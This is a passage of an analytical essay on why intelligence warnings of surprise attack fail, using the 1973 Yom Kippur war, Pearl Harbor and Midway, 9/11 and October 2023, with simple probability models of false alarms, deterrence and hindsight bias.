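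It usually makes sense for an individual expert to rely on his expectations, because experts are right more often than other people. But he will accept a weak report that fits his view and demand strong proof before accepting one that doesn't. If he has put the view in writing, he will be reluctant to retract it, which Grabo called "pride of previous position."

Members of a group can mistake agreement for evidence. Someone who doubts the shared view has to contradict recognised experts and often his own superiors, so he may keep quiet even where the group officially welcomes dissent. Grabo believed that there had probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right. That may be true, but in a large enough office almost every opinion will have a supporter, and the group still needs a way to know in advance which dissenter to believe.

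An organisation then passes the view up to senior officials, who see less of the raw evidence than junior analysts do and have less time for it, so they rely more on what they already think. They may also treat agreement among several offices as independent confirmation when the offices have borrowed the judgement from one another.

An honest analyst can end up ignoring a good deal of evidence by judging each piece separately. Suppose she starts with a 2% probability of war and receives five independent signs, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together the signs multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 40%. But if she finds an innocent explanation for each sign and goes back to 2% before she opens the next report, she will still be at 2% after the fifth, even though she considered each one with some care.

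The signs may not be independent, however. A military exercise would account for troop movements, reserve call-ups, extra ammunition and heavy radio traffic. If one exercise would explain all five signs, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them, and the probability should rise only to about 4%. Whether an analyst can reasonably dismiss the evidence because of an exercise therefore depends on whether the exercise explains all of it.

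### Israel in 1973

Israel depended on warning more than most countries because its first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had chosen a small standing army with large reserves. He wanted the country to develop its economy and call up reservists only when intelligence warned of war. By 1973 Israeli plans assumed that Egypt's preparations would give 48 hours of unmistakable notice, enough to bring the reserves to the border.

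The intelligence branch of the Israeli army, under Major General Eli Zeira, had a theory of when war would come, which Israelis later called "the conception". Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles able to offset the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on reliable information about Egyptian thinking, and several feared crises had ended without war, which seemed to support it. Zeira judged that the Egyptian air force would not be capable of the necessary strikes before the winter of 1973.

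During 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat changed his aim and decided on a limited war with the weapons he already had. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of Sinai under the protection of air defence missiles, to start a political process that might recover the rest. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later claimed that he had passed on information about the new strategy, which Zeira denied. Either way, army intelligence kept watching Egyptian airfields for indicators that were observable and logical but suited to a war Egypt no longer planned to fight.

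In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly precautions, including a partial call-up of reserves. When no attack came, Zeira's reputation rose, and anyone who proposed another mobilisation would have to explain why the new warning was different.

There were more warnings in the autumn. In September King Hussein of Jordan met the prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of a planned Egyptian and Syrian attack. Both armies moved into emergency positions along the borders. Reports came in that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October Israeli eavesdroppers learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. The next night Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for the Mossad, met its director in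 London and warned him of war.

Egypt had prepared an innocent explanation for much of this. Its army had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, and Israeli analysts had learned to expect troop surges that did not lead to war. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it made known that 20,000 reservists had been released. Israel began a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, though its plans required one at least two days before a war. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, starting a war that killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers.

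The exercise could explain the troops at the canal, but not the Soviet families leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this news had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. But he did not abandon the conception, and his research department still held to it a few hours before the attack. As in the pattern Kam described, Zeira interpreted every report through the conception, so he treated one that did not fit as a puzzle about the Soviet Union rather than as evidence against the conception.

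American intelligence did not correct the mistake. A few hours before the Egyptians crossed the canal, the CIA reported that their activities "do not appear to be preparations for a military offensive against Israel," a CIA officer named Allen recalled in a talk covered by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). One common explanation, listed in a later CIA review (2012), is that American analysts expected Israel to notice any major attack on itself and ask for help. The two intelligence services therefore agreed partly because one was relying on the other. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) describes the National Security Agency as certain of Egypt's attack plans, which CIA analysts and policymakers discounted. An NSA historian blamed "self-delusion", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, because Americans assumed that Arab leaders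 knew their armies were weak and would never think of attacking.

The case supports Betts less clearly than it first seems to. Israeli leaders had received many true signals, but their own intelligence branch had also told them that war was improbable, so they had no correct estimate from it to dismiss. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, mainly blamed intelligence officers, who made up most of the people it wanted removed from their posts. Meir had heard Hussein's warning herself, and Elazar had overruled Zeira in the spring and could have done so again. But the failure began with Zeira's analysts, where Kam would have looked for it, and their confidence gave everyone above them a reason to wait.

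### What nine false alarms should do to trust

The cry-wolf effect usually appears in such stories as a human weakness. Up to a point it is correct reasoning. Consider a leader who has no initial view of a source and regards every level of reliability, from always wrong to always right, as equally likely. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, gives the probability that the source's next alarm is true:

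(true alarms so far + 1) / (all alarms so far + 2)

The estimated probability that the next alarm is true is 1/2 before any alarm, 1/3 after one false alarm, and 1/11, or about 9%, after nine false alarms and no true ones. A leader who believed the tenth alarm as readily as the first would be making a mistake.

The leader is right to think that the tenth alarm is probably false, but he should still act on it. In the earlier monthly example, a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so if a needless alert counts as a loss of 1, a miss counts as 50. If the probability of attack is p, the expected loss is 50p from waiting and 1 − p from an alert, which makes the alert the better choice when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. For the tenth alarm, p is 1/11, and the expected loss is about 4.5 from waiting and 0.9 from an alert. With these losses, he would have to hear 50 false alarms in a row before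 Laplace's rule made ignoring the next one the better choice.

| False alarms so far, no true ones | Probability that the next is true | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 16.7 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| 49 | 1/51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Grabo reached a similar view without using algebra. She thought that a report in early December 1941 of even a 10% probability of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet.

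The result depends on how much harm an attack and a needless alert would each do, and on how well the precautions work. If an alert would avoid only half of the damage from an attack, the break-even probability rises from 1/51 to 1/26, and the tenth alarm is still worth acting on. If it would avoid less than a fifth, the leader should not act. He also should not act if a real attack would do less than ten times as much harm as a needless alert. That might be true if the alert could itself start a war, because the harm from a false alarm could then be greater than the cost of mobilisation.

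Kam recommended that intelligence services require less certainty before issuing a warning. By the detection formula, this will produce more hits and more false alarms, so it is good advice only if leaders keep acting on warnings they expect to be false. Otherwise, the extra false alarms will make leaders less likely to trust a true one.

Laplace's rule also assumes that alarms resemble repeated draws from the same urn, but an adversary can arrange for them not to. In *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treats double agents, broken codes and sudden changes of routine as resources. A government reveals them by using them, so it may do better to save them for an important occasion. A double agent may supply true reports for years so that one false report will be believed. Egypt's exercises worked on the same principle. Each autumn that they proved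 harmless, Egypt supplied evidence that the next would be harmless too.

Postponed attacks also mislead a listener who judges warnings by how many earlier ones came true. In the winter of 1939–40 Hitler repeatedly put off his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The deputy of Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, sent some of the warnings through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. They were correct when he gave them. But after several dates had passed without an attack, the Dutch and the French doubted the last warning, and neither alerted its forces for the attack of 10 May 1940. If nine such dates had passed, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of an attack on the tenth at 1 in 11, although the source had been right about the plan every time. It would be fairer to count whether the enemy had ordered the attack rather than whether he carried it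 out, but a government can seldom check that until it captures the enemy's archives.

### The self-defeating warning

A warning may also look false because it worked. If a government responds to a warning by moving troops to the border and the enemy then calls off the invasion, the analyst who gave the warning appears to have raised a false alarm. Grabo noted that successful warnings can go unnoticed even inside a government, because officials can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

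Precautions that deter attacks can make an accurate source look unreliable. If a source gives twenty warnings, ten of them about real plans to attack, and the government's precautions deter eight of those ten attacks, the government sees two attacks and eighteen warnings that no attack followed. It will conclude that the source is right one time in ten, when the source is right half the time. Better precautions would make the record look even worse, because they would deter more of the attacks that could have proved the source right. If the government then decides that the source is worthless and stops taking precautions, it will no longer deter the attacks, and they will show how accurate the source was.

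The Israeli alert of spring 1973 may have been such a case. Sadat may have intended to attack in May and been put off by the precautions, postponed for reasons of his own, or never meant to attack that month. All three explanations fit the absence of an attack, but they should have led Israelis to very different judgments about the warnings and about how far to trust Zeira, who had said that no war was coming. Because the chief of staff had taken precautions, the absence of an attack was weaker evidence for Zeira's view than it appeared.

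This argument is easy to abuse, because any analyst with a poor record can claim that his warnings frightened the enemy away. Sometimes the claim can be checked. Barnea gives the example of Israel's domestic security service, which warned in the 1980s of a Jewish underground group's plan to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque. Police who stop such a plot can arrest and question the plotters, whereas an invasion that a foreign leader cancels leaves little evidence. A government can still compare the warnings it acted on with those it ignored, since it did nothing to prevent the events that the ignored warnings predicted. In 1973 Israel's leaders acted on the spring warnings but were slow to act on the autumn ones, and war came only in the autumn. That is what one would expect if the precautions had worked, but two cases cannot rule out coincidence.

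### Irrational leaders or poor warnings?

Betts and Kam chose cases in which the attack came, so every leader in them who waited was wrong. Judging whether waiting is generally unreasonable would also require cases in which a leader heard a similar warning, waited, and was right, and few historians study these. Betts was right to compare several disasters instead of generalising from one, but his comparison still lacks those cases. His evidence shows that warning often fails to produce a response, but not how often leaders should have responded.

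A better test is whether a leader's response fits both the probability of the threat and the damage it could do. By this test, a leader can reasonably doubt a warning and still be wrong to do nothing. Israel's leaders did badly on it in October 1973. Even a small probability of war would have justified mobilising at least part of the reserves a few days earlier, given the damage Israel risked by facing two armies without them. Barnea makes a similar argument about the early hours of 7 October 2023, before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israeli officers thought an attack was improbable because they believed Hamas was deterred. Barnea argues that they should have given more weight to the damage if they were wrong, put the forces on alert and sent reinforcements.

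He also mentions another reading of that night, in which the officers underestimated the damage as well as the probability, because they thought too little of Hamas and too much of their own defences. This reading is more forgiving of the decision but also more troubling, because contempt for an enemy makes an attack seem both less likely and less damaging, and both errors discourage action. The example gives the ratio of 50 to 1, but a real leader has to estimate how much worse an attack would be than an alert. Someone who believes it would be only five times as bad will not act unless the probability of an attack is above 1 in 6.

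The former officer in The Cipher Brief gives a reason why a leader might behave this way without misjudging anything. A politician who acts on a warning that proves false loses political capital and reputation, and everyone knows the decision was his. If he ignores a warning that proves true, he shares the blame with predecessors, colleagues and the intelligence services. So a disaster that harms the country 50 times as much as a needless alert may harm him only five times as much. With those ratios, acting is better for the country if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 51, but better for him only if it is above 1 in 6. After nine false alarms the probability is 1 in 11, so he will wait, although the country would be better off if he acted. Teaching him about probability would not change his mind, and a better warning would do so only if it raised the probability above 1 in 6.

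## Is surprise inevitable or preventable?

If leaders sometimes have good reasons to wait, and an attacker can give them more, reforming the intelligence services may not prevent the next surprise. Handel and Betts reached that conclusion in the 1970s. Ariel Levite, David Kahn and Erik Dahl have since argued that it was too pessimistic, because some governments did see an attack coming and acted in time.

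### Handel's paradoxes

Handel expressed his pessimism in five paradoxes. One is that a warning that prevents an attack looks false afterward. Another is that analysts cannot tell valid reports from invalid ones in advance, so they have to treat both alike, and for practical purposes everything is noise. He also thought that a calm period can hide preparations for war, because observers get used to the calm, and that a successful intelligence service is dangerous, because people stop questioning it.

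Israel's trust in Zeira shows that a good record can do harm. After the false alarm of May 1973, Elazar, who had ordered the precautions, lost credibility with his intelligence officers. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, which Betts based on Handel's account, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues.

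Handel later added that more information brings more noise and takes longer to sort, so the answer may come too late. As the arithmetic of combined sources showed, this is a strong argument against indiscriminate collection but a weak one against adding good, independent sources.

Handel's best-known paradox is that "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems." A defender who thinks an attack would be very risky does not expect it or guard against it, which makes the attack less risky. In his lecture *Theory of Surprise*, the American political scientist James Wirtz credits Handel with the insight but says Handel never fully explained how victims contribute to their own defeat.

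Wirtz argues that surprise helps a weak attacker by temporarily removing the opponent from the fight. A unit can then calculate when it will arrive from its speed along the road, without allowing for blown bridges or enemy tanks. A weak side can therefore plan operations it could never carry out in open war. The stronger side judges the same plan by what would happen if it fought back, and finds the plan absurd. It can be right about that and still be surprised. Before the Tet Offensive, American analysts dismissed reports that the Communists planned to start a popular uprising in South Vietnam, because they correctly believed that the population would not rise. In September 1962, the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, because doing so would be too risky. Khrushchev's own advisers had warned him of the risk, and he went ahead.

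Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies this to the Hamas attack of 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the attack plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it. The officers who received such reports mostly doubted Hamas's ability to carry out the plan, not the reports themselves. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier at no more than a few places. About 4,000 attackers broke through at some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Wirtz thinks Israeli officers had pictured Hamas fighting an alert army and did not consider how far it would get if the army was not alert, which their own disbelief made more likely.

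A small game with invented numbers shows how much of this could happen even if nobody was foolish. Each month a defender decides whether to go on alert, and an attacker decides whether to attack. Attacking an unprepared defender brings the attacker a gain of G, and attacking an alert one costs him L. If the defender were always on alert, nobody would attack and he could save money by standing down. If he never were, the attacker would attack every time. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and the attacker has no reason to prefer attacking to waiting when the defender's probability of being on alert is

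G / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the defender is on alert half the time, so an attack catches him unprepared 50% of the time. If the attacker would lose four times as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, the defender is on alert only one month in five, and an attack catches him unprepared 80% of the time. So the more the attacker has to lose, the less a sensible defender guards against him. This is Handel's paradox, except that the attacker's expected gain is zero in both cases, because the risk of being caught falls only enough to offset the larger loss.

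The defender is indifferent between alerting and not alerting when the probability of attack is at the break-even level, which was about 2% in the earlier example, where a missed attack was 50 times as bad as a needless alert. If G and L are equal, surprise attacks then succeed in about 1% of months, even though both sides are reasoning correctly. But if a needless alert were only half as bad, the break-even probability would fall to about 1%, and there would be about half as many surprises.

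### Six remedies and their side effects

Betts reviewed the usual proposals for reform and thought each was either impractical, because leaders lack the time, or likely to create a new problem while solving an old one.

Worst-case analysis means acting on the most dangerous reading of ambiguous evidence. It would have led Israel to mobilise in October 1973, but also during Egypt's earlier exercises. In *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, Trujillo (2012) applies Betts's theory to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and explains that when every threat counts as serious, people become less sensitive to the real ones. Like Kam's advice to warn with less certainty, worst-case analysis lowers the threshold for an alarm without improving the evidence.

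Another proposal is multiple advocacy, in which officials with different views argue in front of the leader. Alexander George's 1972 version required the advocates to be roughly equal in power, competence, information and bargaining skill. Betts replied that nobody can equalise these by design. If somebody did, the arrangement would strengthen mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and a non-expert leader would have to choose between experts who disagreed. Trujillo adds that the leader may choose the expert who supports the policy he already prefers.

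The United States tried a version of this in 1976, when the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, write their own estimate of Soviet strategic forces from the evidence its analysts had used. Team B was much more alarmed than the agency, and later evidence showed that it had exaggerated several Soviet programmes. The exercise exposed assumptions in the official estimate, but it left readers in 1976 with two confident, incompatible estimates and little to help them choose between them.

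A devil's advocate, unlike a rival expert, argues against the agreed view as a duty, whatever he believes. The CIA's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, by James Marchio, describes an attempt to give American intelligence one. Three weeks after the war broke out, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Kissinger that the agencies needed an automatic challenge to their consensus. His staff tried the idea at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and in November produced a proposal based on interviews with current and former managers.

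Most of the managers disliked the proposed post. Some thought analysts should test one another's arguments while writing, rather than face an appointed opponent afterwards. Others said a person known to be playing a role gets pushed into increasingly extreme positions. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the agencies themselves had no reason to believe. The staff noted that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. The agencies never set up the post, although Marchio thinks the attempt influenced later work, including the Red Cell, a unit the CIA created after September 2001 to challenge accepted views.

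The managers had a point, and the likelihood ratio makes it clearer. An advocate who must object to every estimate objects whether the estimate is right or wrong, so the fact that he objected is not evidence, though the content of his argument can be. As Trujillo summarises him, Betts worried that readers might take a frivolous objection seriously because it comes through an official channel, or ignore a serious one because somebody was obliged to make it. Israeli military intelligence created a unit of this kind after 1973, and it still existed in October 2023.

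Some of the managers supported a narrower use of worst-case analysis. A former official thought analysts should state their judgement as firmly as the evidence allowed, and add one only where being wrong would do very serious harm to the United States. This is close to the rule that a response should depend on damage as well as probability, and it avoids much of Betts's objection because it doesn't treat every threat alike.

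Governments most often respond to surprise by reorganising their intelligence services. Betts compared the reforms that Israelis proposed after the 1973 war with their American equivalents. The Israelis proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, stronger research in the foreign ministry, more independence for civilian intelligence, and a central body to evaluate intelligence. The United States already had a director of central intelligence, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the CIA, and a long-standing central evaluation body, which it replaced in 1973. Yet American analysts also failed to predict the war. This is only one case, and the Americans may have failed because they were relying on Israel, but it gives reason to doubt that such reforms prevent surprise.

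Merging agencies may stop them from withholding information from each other, but it also makes their errors more alike, so each adds less to what the others know. A merger helps only if the additional sharing is worth more than the lost independence. Pressure to share or restrict information also shifts with the latest scandal. In a review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that after September 2001 the main recommendation was to share more. About a decade earlier, when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was found to be spying for Moscow, overseers had asked for tighter restrictions.

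The effect of rewarding analysts for being right depends on what the agency counts. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he denied predictions of war, and he was wrong only twice. He would have earned a bonus for annual accuracy in 45 of 47 years. If the agency punished him severely for the two misses instead, he would start predicting war every year.

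The remaining remedy is to teach people about their own biases. Trujillo reports that Betts thought this would be most useful for leaders, whose preconceptions he blamed for the worst failures, but least likely to happen with them because they lack the time and interest. Betts wrote that as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. He wanted a director of intelligence who was both a professional analyst and a skilled politician, able to explain to a president why the agencies disagreed. This would depend on finding such a person and on the president being willing to listen.

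Betts also expected good reforms to decay. They take time and money every year, and a warning system's users see little benefit in a year when nothing happens.

These are good reasons to doubt any single cure, but they don't show that the side effects are as large as the benefits. Punishing missed warnings and assuming the worst only trade misses for false alarms, whereas better evidence can reduce both. Betts's argument is much weaker against reforms that obtain better sources.

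### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that major intelligence failures are inevitable even though there are always accurate signals somewhere in the system beforehand. This paradox keeps scholars looking for a better way to use the signals. It also depends on what counts as an accurate signal, since a historian who knows the outcome can probably find one in any large archive.

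"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some surprise will happen somewhere, that no reform can make surprises rarer, or that nobody could have averted a particular surprise. Writers on both sides sometimes defend one of these claims and then draw conclusions from another.

A country that faces many serious threats will almost certainly be surprised by at least one. Suppose it faces 50 over several decades, and each has an independent 10% chance of surprising it. The probability of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If a reform cuts each threat's chance to 5%, that probability is still 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but the expected number of surprises falls from 5 to 2.5. A government that judged the reform by whether surprise ever happened again would probably call it a failure, despite this improvement.

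Betts, as quoted by Trujillo, accepted that marginal reforms "may reduce the probability of error". Handel ended his article on the 1973 war with practical lessons, although he did not think they could guarantee safety. He recommended competing intelligence agencies, devil's advocates and detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, according to a copy of the lessons in private reading notes. Betts criticised a rather similar list of remedies a year later, so the two founders of the inevitability school disagreed about what to do.

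The best evidence that reform achieves little is the historical record of surprise attacks. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Azar Gat, 2024), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists 13 attempts in the twentieth century to open a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 succeeded. Gat says the list is complete, and he argues that groupthink and closed minds cannot fully explain why the victims were caught off guard, because they had very different leaders and institutions.

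Thirteen out of thirteen is impressive, but even if the cases were independent, a true success rate of 80% would produce that result about one time in eighteen. The list also depends on Gat's definitions. It leaves out the German invasion of Denmark and Norway, the first of Kam's cases, although including it would strengthen Gat's argument.

A more serious difficulty is that attackers can see whether the victim is ready. Suppose governments planned 26 surprise attacks, half of the intended victims noticed and went on alert, and the attackers then called those attacks off. The historical record would show 13 attacks and 13 surprises, although warning had worked half the time. Gat replies that an unbroken record is astonishing even so, but it is less astonishing if attackers go ahead mostly when they expect to succeed. His list shows that victims are very likely to be surprised once an attack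 goes ahead, but not how often warning prevents one.

The claim that nobody could have averted a particular surprise needs still more evidence, because its truth depends on how far back one starts. On 6 December 1941, an analyst with the reports then in Washington could hardly have predicted the attack on Hawaii, but someone who had started building better sources five years earlier might have.

### Levite, Kahn and the Battle of Midway

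David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that the failure was one of collection and that Wohlstetter had wrongly blamed analysis. No intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so better analysis would not have uncovered a warning. He suggested that the United States might have foreseen the attack if, years earlier, it had placed spies in senior Japanese naval circles, photographed the Japanese fleet regularly from the air, or sent ships close to Japan to intercept naval radio for a much larger team of codebreakers.

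Levite had reached a similar view in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He thought that earlier writers had studied cases in which the information was poor, and had called it good only because they knew what happened next. They therefore concluded, as Betts did, that good warnings usually arrive and leaders usually ignore them, which would mean that better information makes little difference. To test this, Levite compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, where the same navy faced the same enemy six months later and was not surprised.

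By the spring of 1942, American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. They learned that Japan was preparing a large operation against a place it called AF. Rochefort believed AF was Midway, a small American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii, but some officials in Washington doubted it. His unit arranged for Midway to report in an uncoded radio message that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of fresh water.

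Unlike the consular messages of 1941, this evidence came from a test the Americans had designed to separate two hypotheses. Suppose the Japanese had a 50% chance of sending such a message if AF was Midway and a 1% chance if it was somewhere else. The likelihood ratio would be 50, and a sceptic who had given Midway only a 10% chance would have to raise that to about 85%. With evidence this strong, an analyst can change her superior's mind even if they began with different expectations.

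Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet after Pearl Harbor, accepted the warning. He recalled his carriers from the South Pacific and placed them northeast of Midway before the Japanese arrived. On 4 June the Japanese appeared almost exactly where and when his intelligence officer had forecast. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

In *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, a review of Levite's book, Betts (1989) objected that Midway was not a fair comparison because the United States and Japan were already at war in June 1942. Nimitz did not have to decide whether Japan would fight, and he did not risk provoking it or frightening a public still at peace. Levite defended his argument in the same journal.

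Betts's objection is strong. Gat makes a similar distinction: surprise attacks during wars sometimes fail, whereas those that open wars have succeeded. Wirtz credits American intelligence with denying Japan surprise at Midway, but he also points out that a carrier raid was no longer a new idea. Pearl Harbor had made everyone think such a raid more likely. In 1942, officials had better evidence and also needed less of it, and comparing the two battles cannot separate these effects.

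Levite's comparison still shows that the US Navy avoided surprise at Midway within six months of Pearl Harbor, with much the same officers and bureaucratic rivalries, and with a sceptical headquarters in Washington. This would be hard to explain if surprise came mainly from fixed limits of the human mind. A better test would be a country at peace that received intelligence as good as Rochefort's about an attack that would start a war. The American warning over Ukraine in 2022 comes closest, since it gave the planned date. It didn't persuade Ukraine's leaders, which supports Betts, but they had to rely on another government's word, whereas Nimitz had his own codebreakers.

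### Dahl's cases and the plots that failed

Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, combines the two sides of this dispute in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argues that general warnings are fairly easy to obtain but rarely prevent an attack, and that prevention usually requires both precise, tactical intelligence about the particular plot and a leader who is receptive to it.

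Dahl compared successes with failures, as Levite had. The United States had only general warnings before Pearl Harbor, but before Midway it had precise intelligence and a commander, Nimitz, who acted on it. Before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, there were general warnings about security, and the ambassador in Nairobi had asked Washington for a safer building but did not get one.

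His terrorism counterpart to Midway is a 1993 plot in New York. The FBI had an informant, Emad Salem, among the followers of the Egyptian cleric Omar Abdel-Rahman, but dropped him in 1992 after a dispute over the terms of his work. In February 1993 men linked to the group bombed the World Trade Center. The FBI took Salem back, and he recorded the plotters as they prepared to bomb the United Nations headquarters and the road tunnels under the Hudson River. Agents arrested them in June. Salem had changed little as a source, but the FBI had become more willing to use him, perhaps because it had failed to prevent the February attack. If so, agencies may often become receptive to warnings only after a disaster.

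In *The Plots That Failed* (2011), Dahl also collected 176 plots against American targets over 25 years that the authorities had foiled or that had failed for other reasons. He found that informants, tips from the public and ordinary police work did more to stop them than analysts piecing together scattered clues. His study is useful because most of the literature covers only disasters. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduces a discussion with Betts by noting that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention.

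But a collection of failed plots has the opposite bias. It can show how many foiled plots involved a precise tip, but not how often a precise tip leads to prevention. Suppose 80 of 100 foiled plots involved a tip, and another 20 plots succeeded. The value of the tips depends on how many of the successful plots also produced one, which the collection doesn't include. If 4 did, the police stopped 95% of the plots with a tip (80 of 84) and 56% of those without one (20 of 36), and tips would look very valuable. If 16 did, the police stopped 83% of the plots in both groups (80 of 96 and 20 of 24), and the tips would have made no difference.

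Terrorist plots are also easier to stop with precise intelligence than wars are, because police can arrest a small group of plotters but not an army. In some American cases, the informant or undercover officer supplied the supposed bomb, so the attack could not have surprised the authorities, and the suspects may not have been able to carry it out without help. Dahl's finding is therefore more secure for terrorism than for the military attacks that Betts and Handel mainly had in mind.

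The two sides disagree again about the attacks of September 2001. Dahl thinks the government had plenty of strategic warning but lacked the precise intelligence that might have stopped the hijackers. Trujillo follows the scholar Stephen Marrin in calling the attacks a failure of policy. Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers knew that Osama bin Laden was a serious threat, and a briefing on 6 August 2001 mentioned hijackings and possible targets. Yet on 4 September Bush's cabinet was still considering a draft of its new policy. Trujillo also points out that the government had gone on broad alert before the millennium celebrations but did not do so again in the summer of 2001.

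The millennium alert is a difficult case for Dahl's claim that general warning rarely produces action. But officials knew which night to worry about, and an alert lasting a few weeks is much easier to sustain than an open-ended one. A known date may therefore partly substitute for precise intelligence, even when the plot itself is unknown.

How much Dahl's argument helps a government also depends on how often precise intelligence is available. CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, tells analysts to assume that clear, timely and actionable reporting will remain the exception. That may be too pessimistic, because the sample includes only surprises, and good reporting would have kept some attacks from being surprises.

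### What would count against each side

Betts's view of remedies is easier to test than the claim that some surprise will happen eventually, which nobody could expect to disprove. A government could compare its misses and false alarms before and after a reform, counting the threats that never became attacks, and see whether both had fallen. His view would gain support if one always rose when the other fell, but he would be wrong about any new source or procedure that lowered both for a long time. Handel's paradox about risk predicts that defenders will be less prepared for reckless plans than for cautious ones, and a record of plans that defenders discovered in time could show whether this is true.

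Levite's and Kahn's arguments would be weakened if a government had read specific, reliable intelligence of an attack beforehand and was still surprised. Stalin's case comes close, since Soviet agents warned him of the German invasion and some gave an approximate date. Levite could answer that the warnings gave several different dates and that Stalin had reason to suspect British deception. Jericho Wall also comes close, but it gave the method and place of the attack, not the day.

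Dahl can explain both cases by saying that Stalin and the Israeli officers were not receptive. But if the only evidence of receptivity is whether the leader acted, every failure will confirm his theory. Testing the theory requires judging receptivity before the outcome is known, for example from how often a leader meets his intelligence officers, whether he has acted on their earlier warnings, and whether he has a plan for the attack they describe. Nimitz would probably have scored well in May 1942. If leaders who scored equally well were often surprised despite precise warnings, or if leaders who scored badly usually acted on them, Dahl would have to give up one of his two conditions.

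## Did the warning signs stand out before the event?

The dispute over remedies depends partly on whether reports of a coming attack usually look different from ordinary reports. If they do, a government caught by surprise has misread them and could learn to read them better. If they look much the same, better reading will achieve little, and Levite and Kahn were right to ask for better sources. Wirtz has called the belief that the signs are always there the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". Most of the evidence for this belief comes from case studies, and even careful ones cannot settle the question.

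A case study starts from a surprising event and searches earlier files for warnings. Suppose an intelligence service files 100,000 reports a year, and one in a thousand looks, by chance, like evidence of preparation for an attack on any given port. After an attack on Honolulu, a historian would find about 100 apparent warnings in a year's reports. The same search for Seattle would find about as many, but nobody does it because Seattle wasn't attacked. To learn whether the Honolulu warnings were unusual, someone would have to search just as hard for signs of attacks that never happened.

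Even in a comparison of failures with successes, such as Dahl's, the researcher knows how each case ended when he decides which reports mattered.

### How knowing the ending changes judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as having been foreseeable. In Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiments, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, one of them a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to *Hindsight bias*, an article on the site GreaterWrong, there were five groups of students and four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told the ending, and each of the other four was told that a different ending was the real one. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending, with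 the estimates totalling 100%, and rated how relevant each fact in the account had been.

People who believed that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, whether or not it really had and however likely it had looked. The belief also changed which facts they judged relevant. The second result matters more for Wohlstetter's theory, because a historian who sorts reports into signals and noise is rating their relevance to an outcome he already knows. Participants were largely unaware of the effect. They overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome and, in a further experiment, what other people had known.

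In a later experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7% under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. Knowing the outcome raised its odds about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would. The analyst in the earlier monthly example needed a ratio of 1.98 to raise an alarm, so hindsight bias of this size could make a rather weak report look almost strong enough to justify one.

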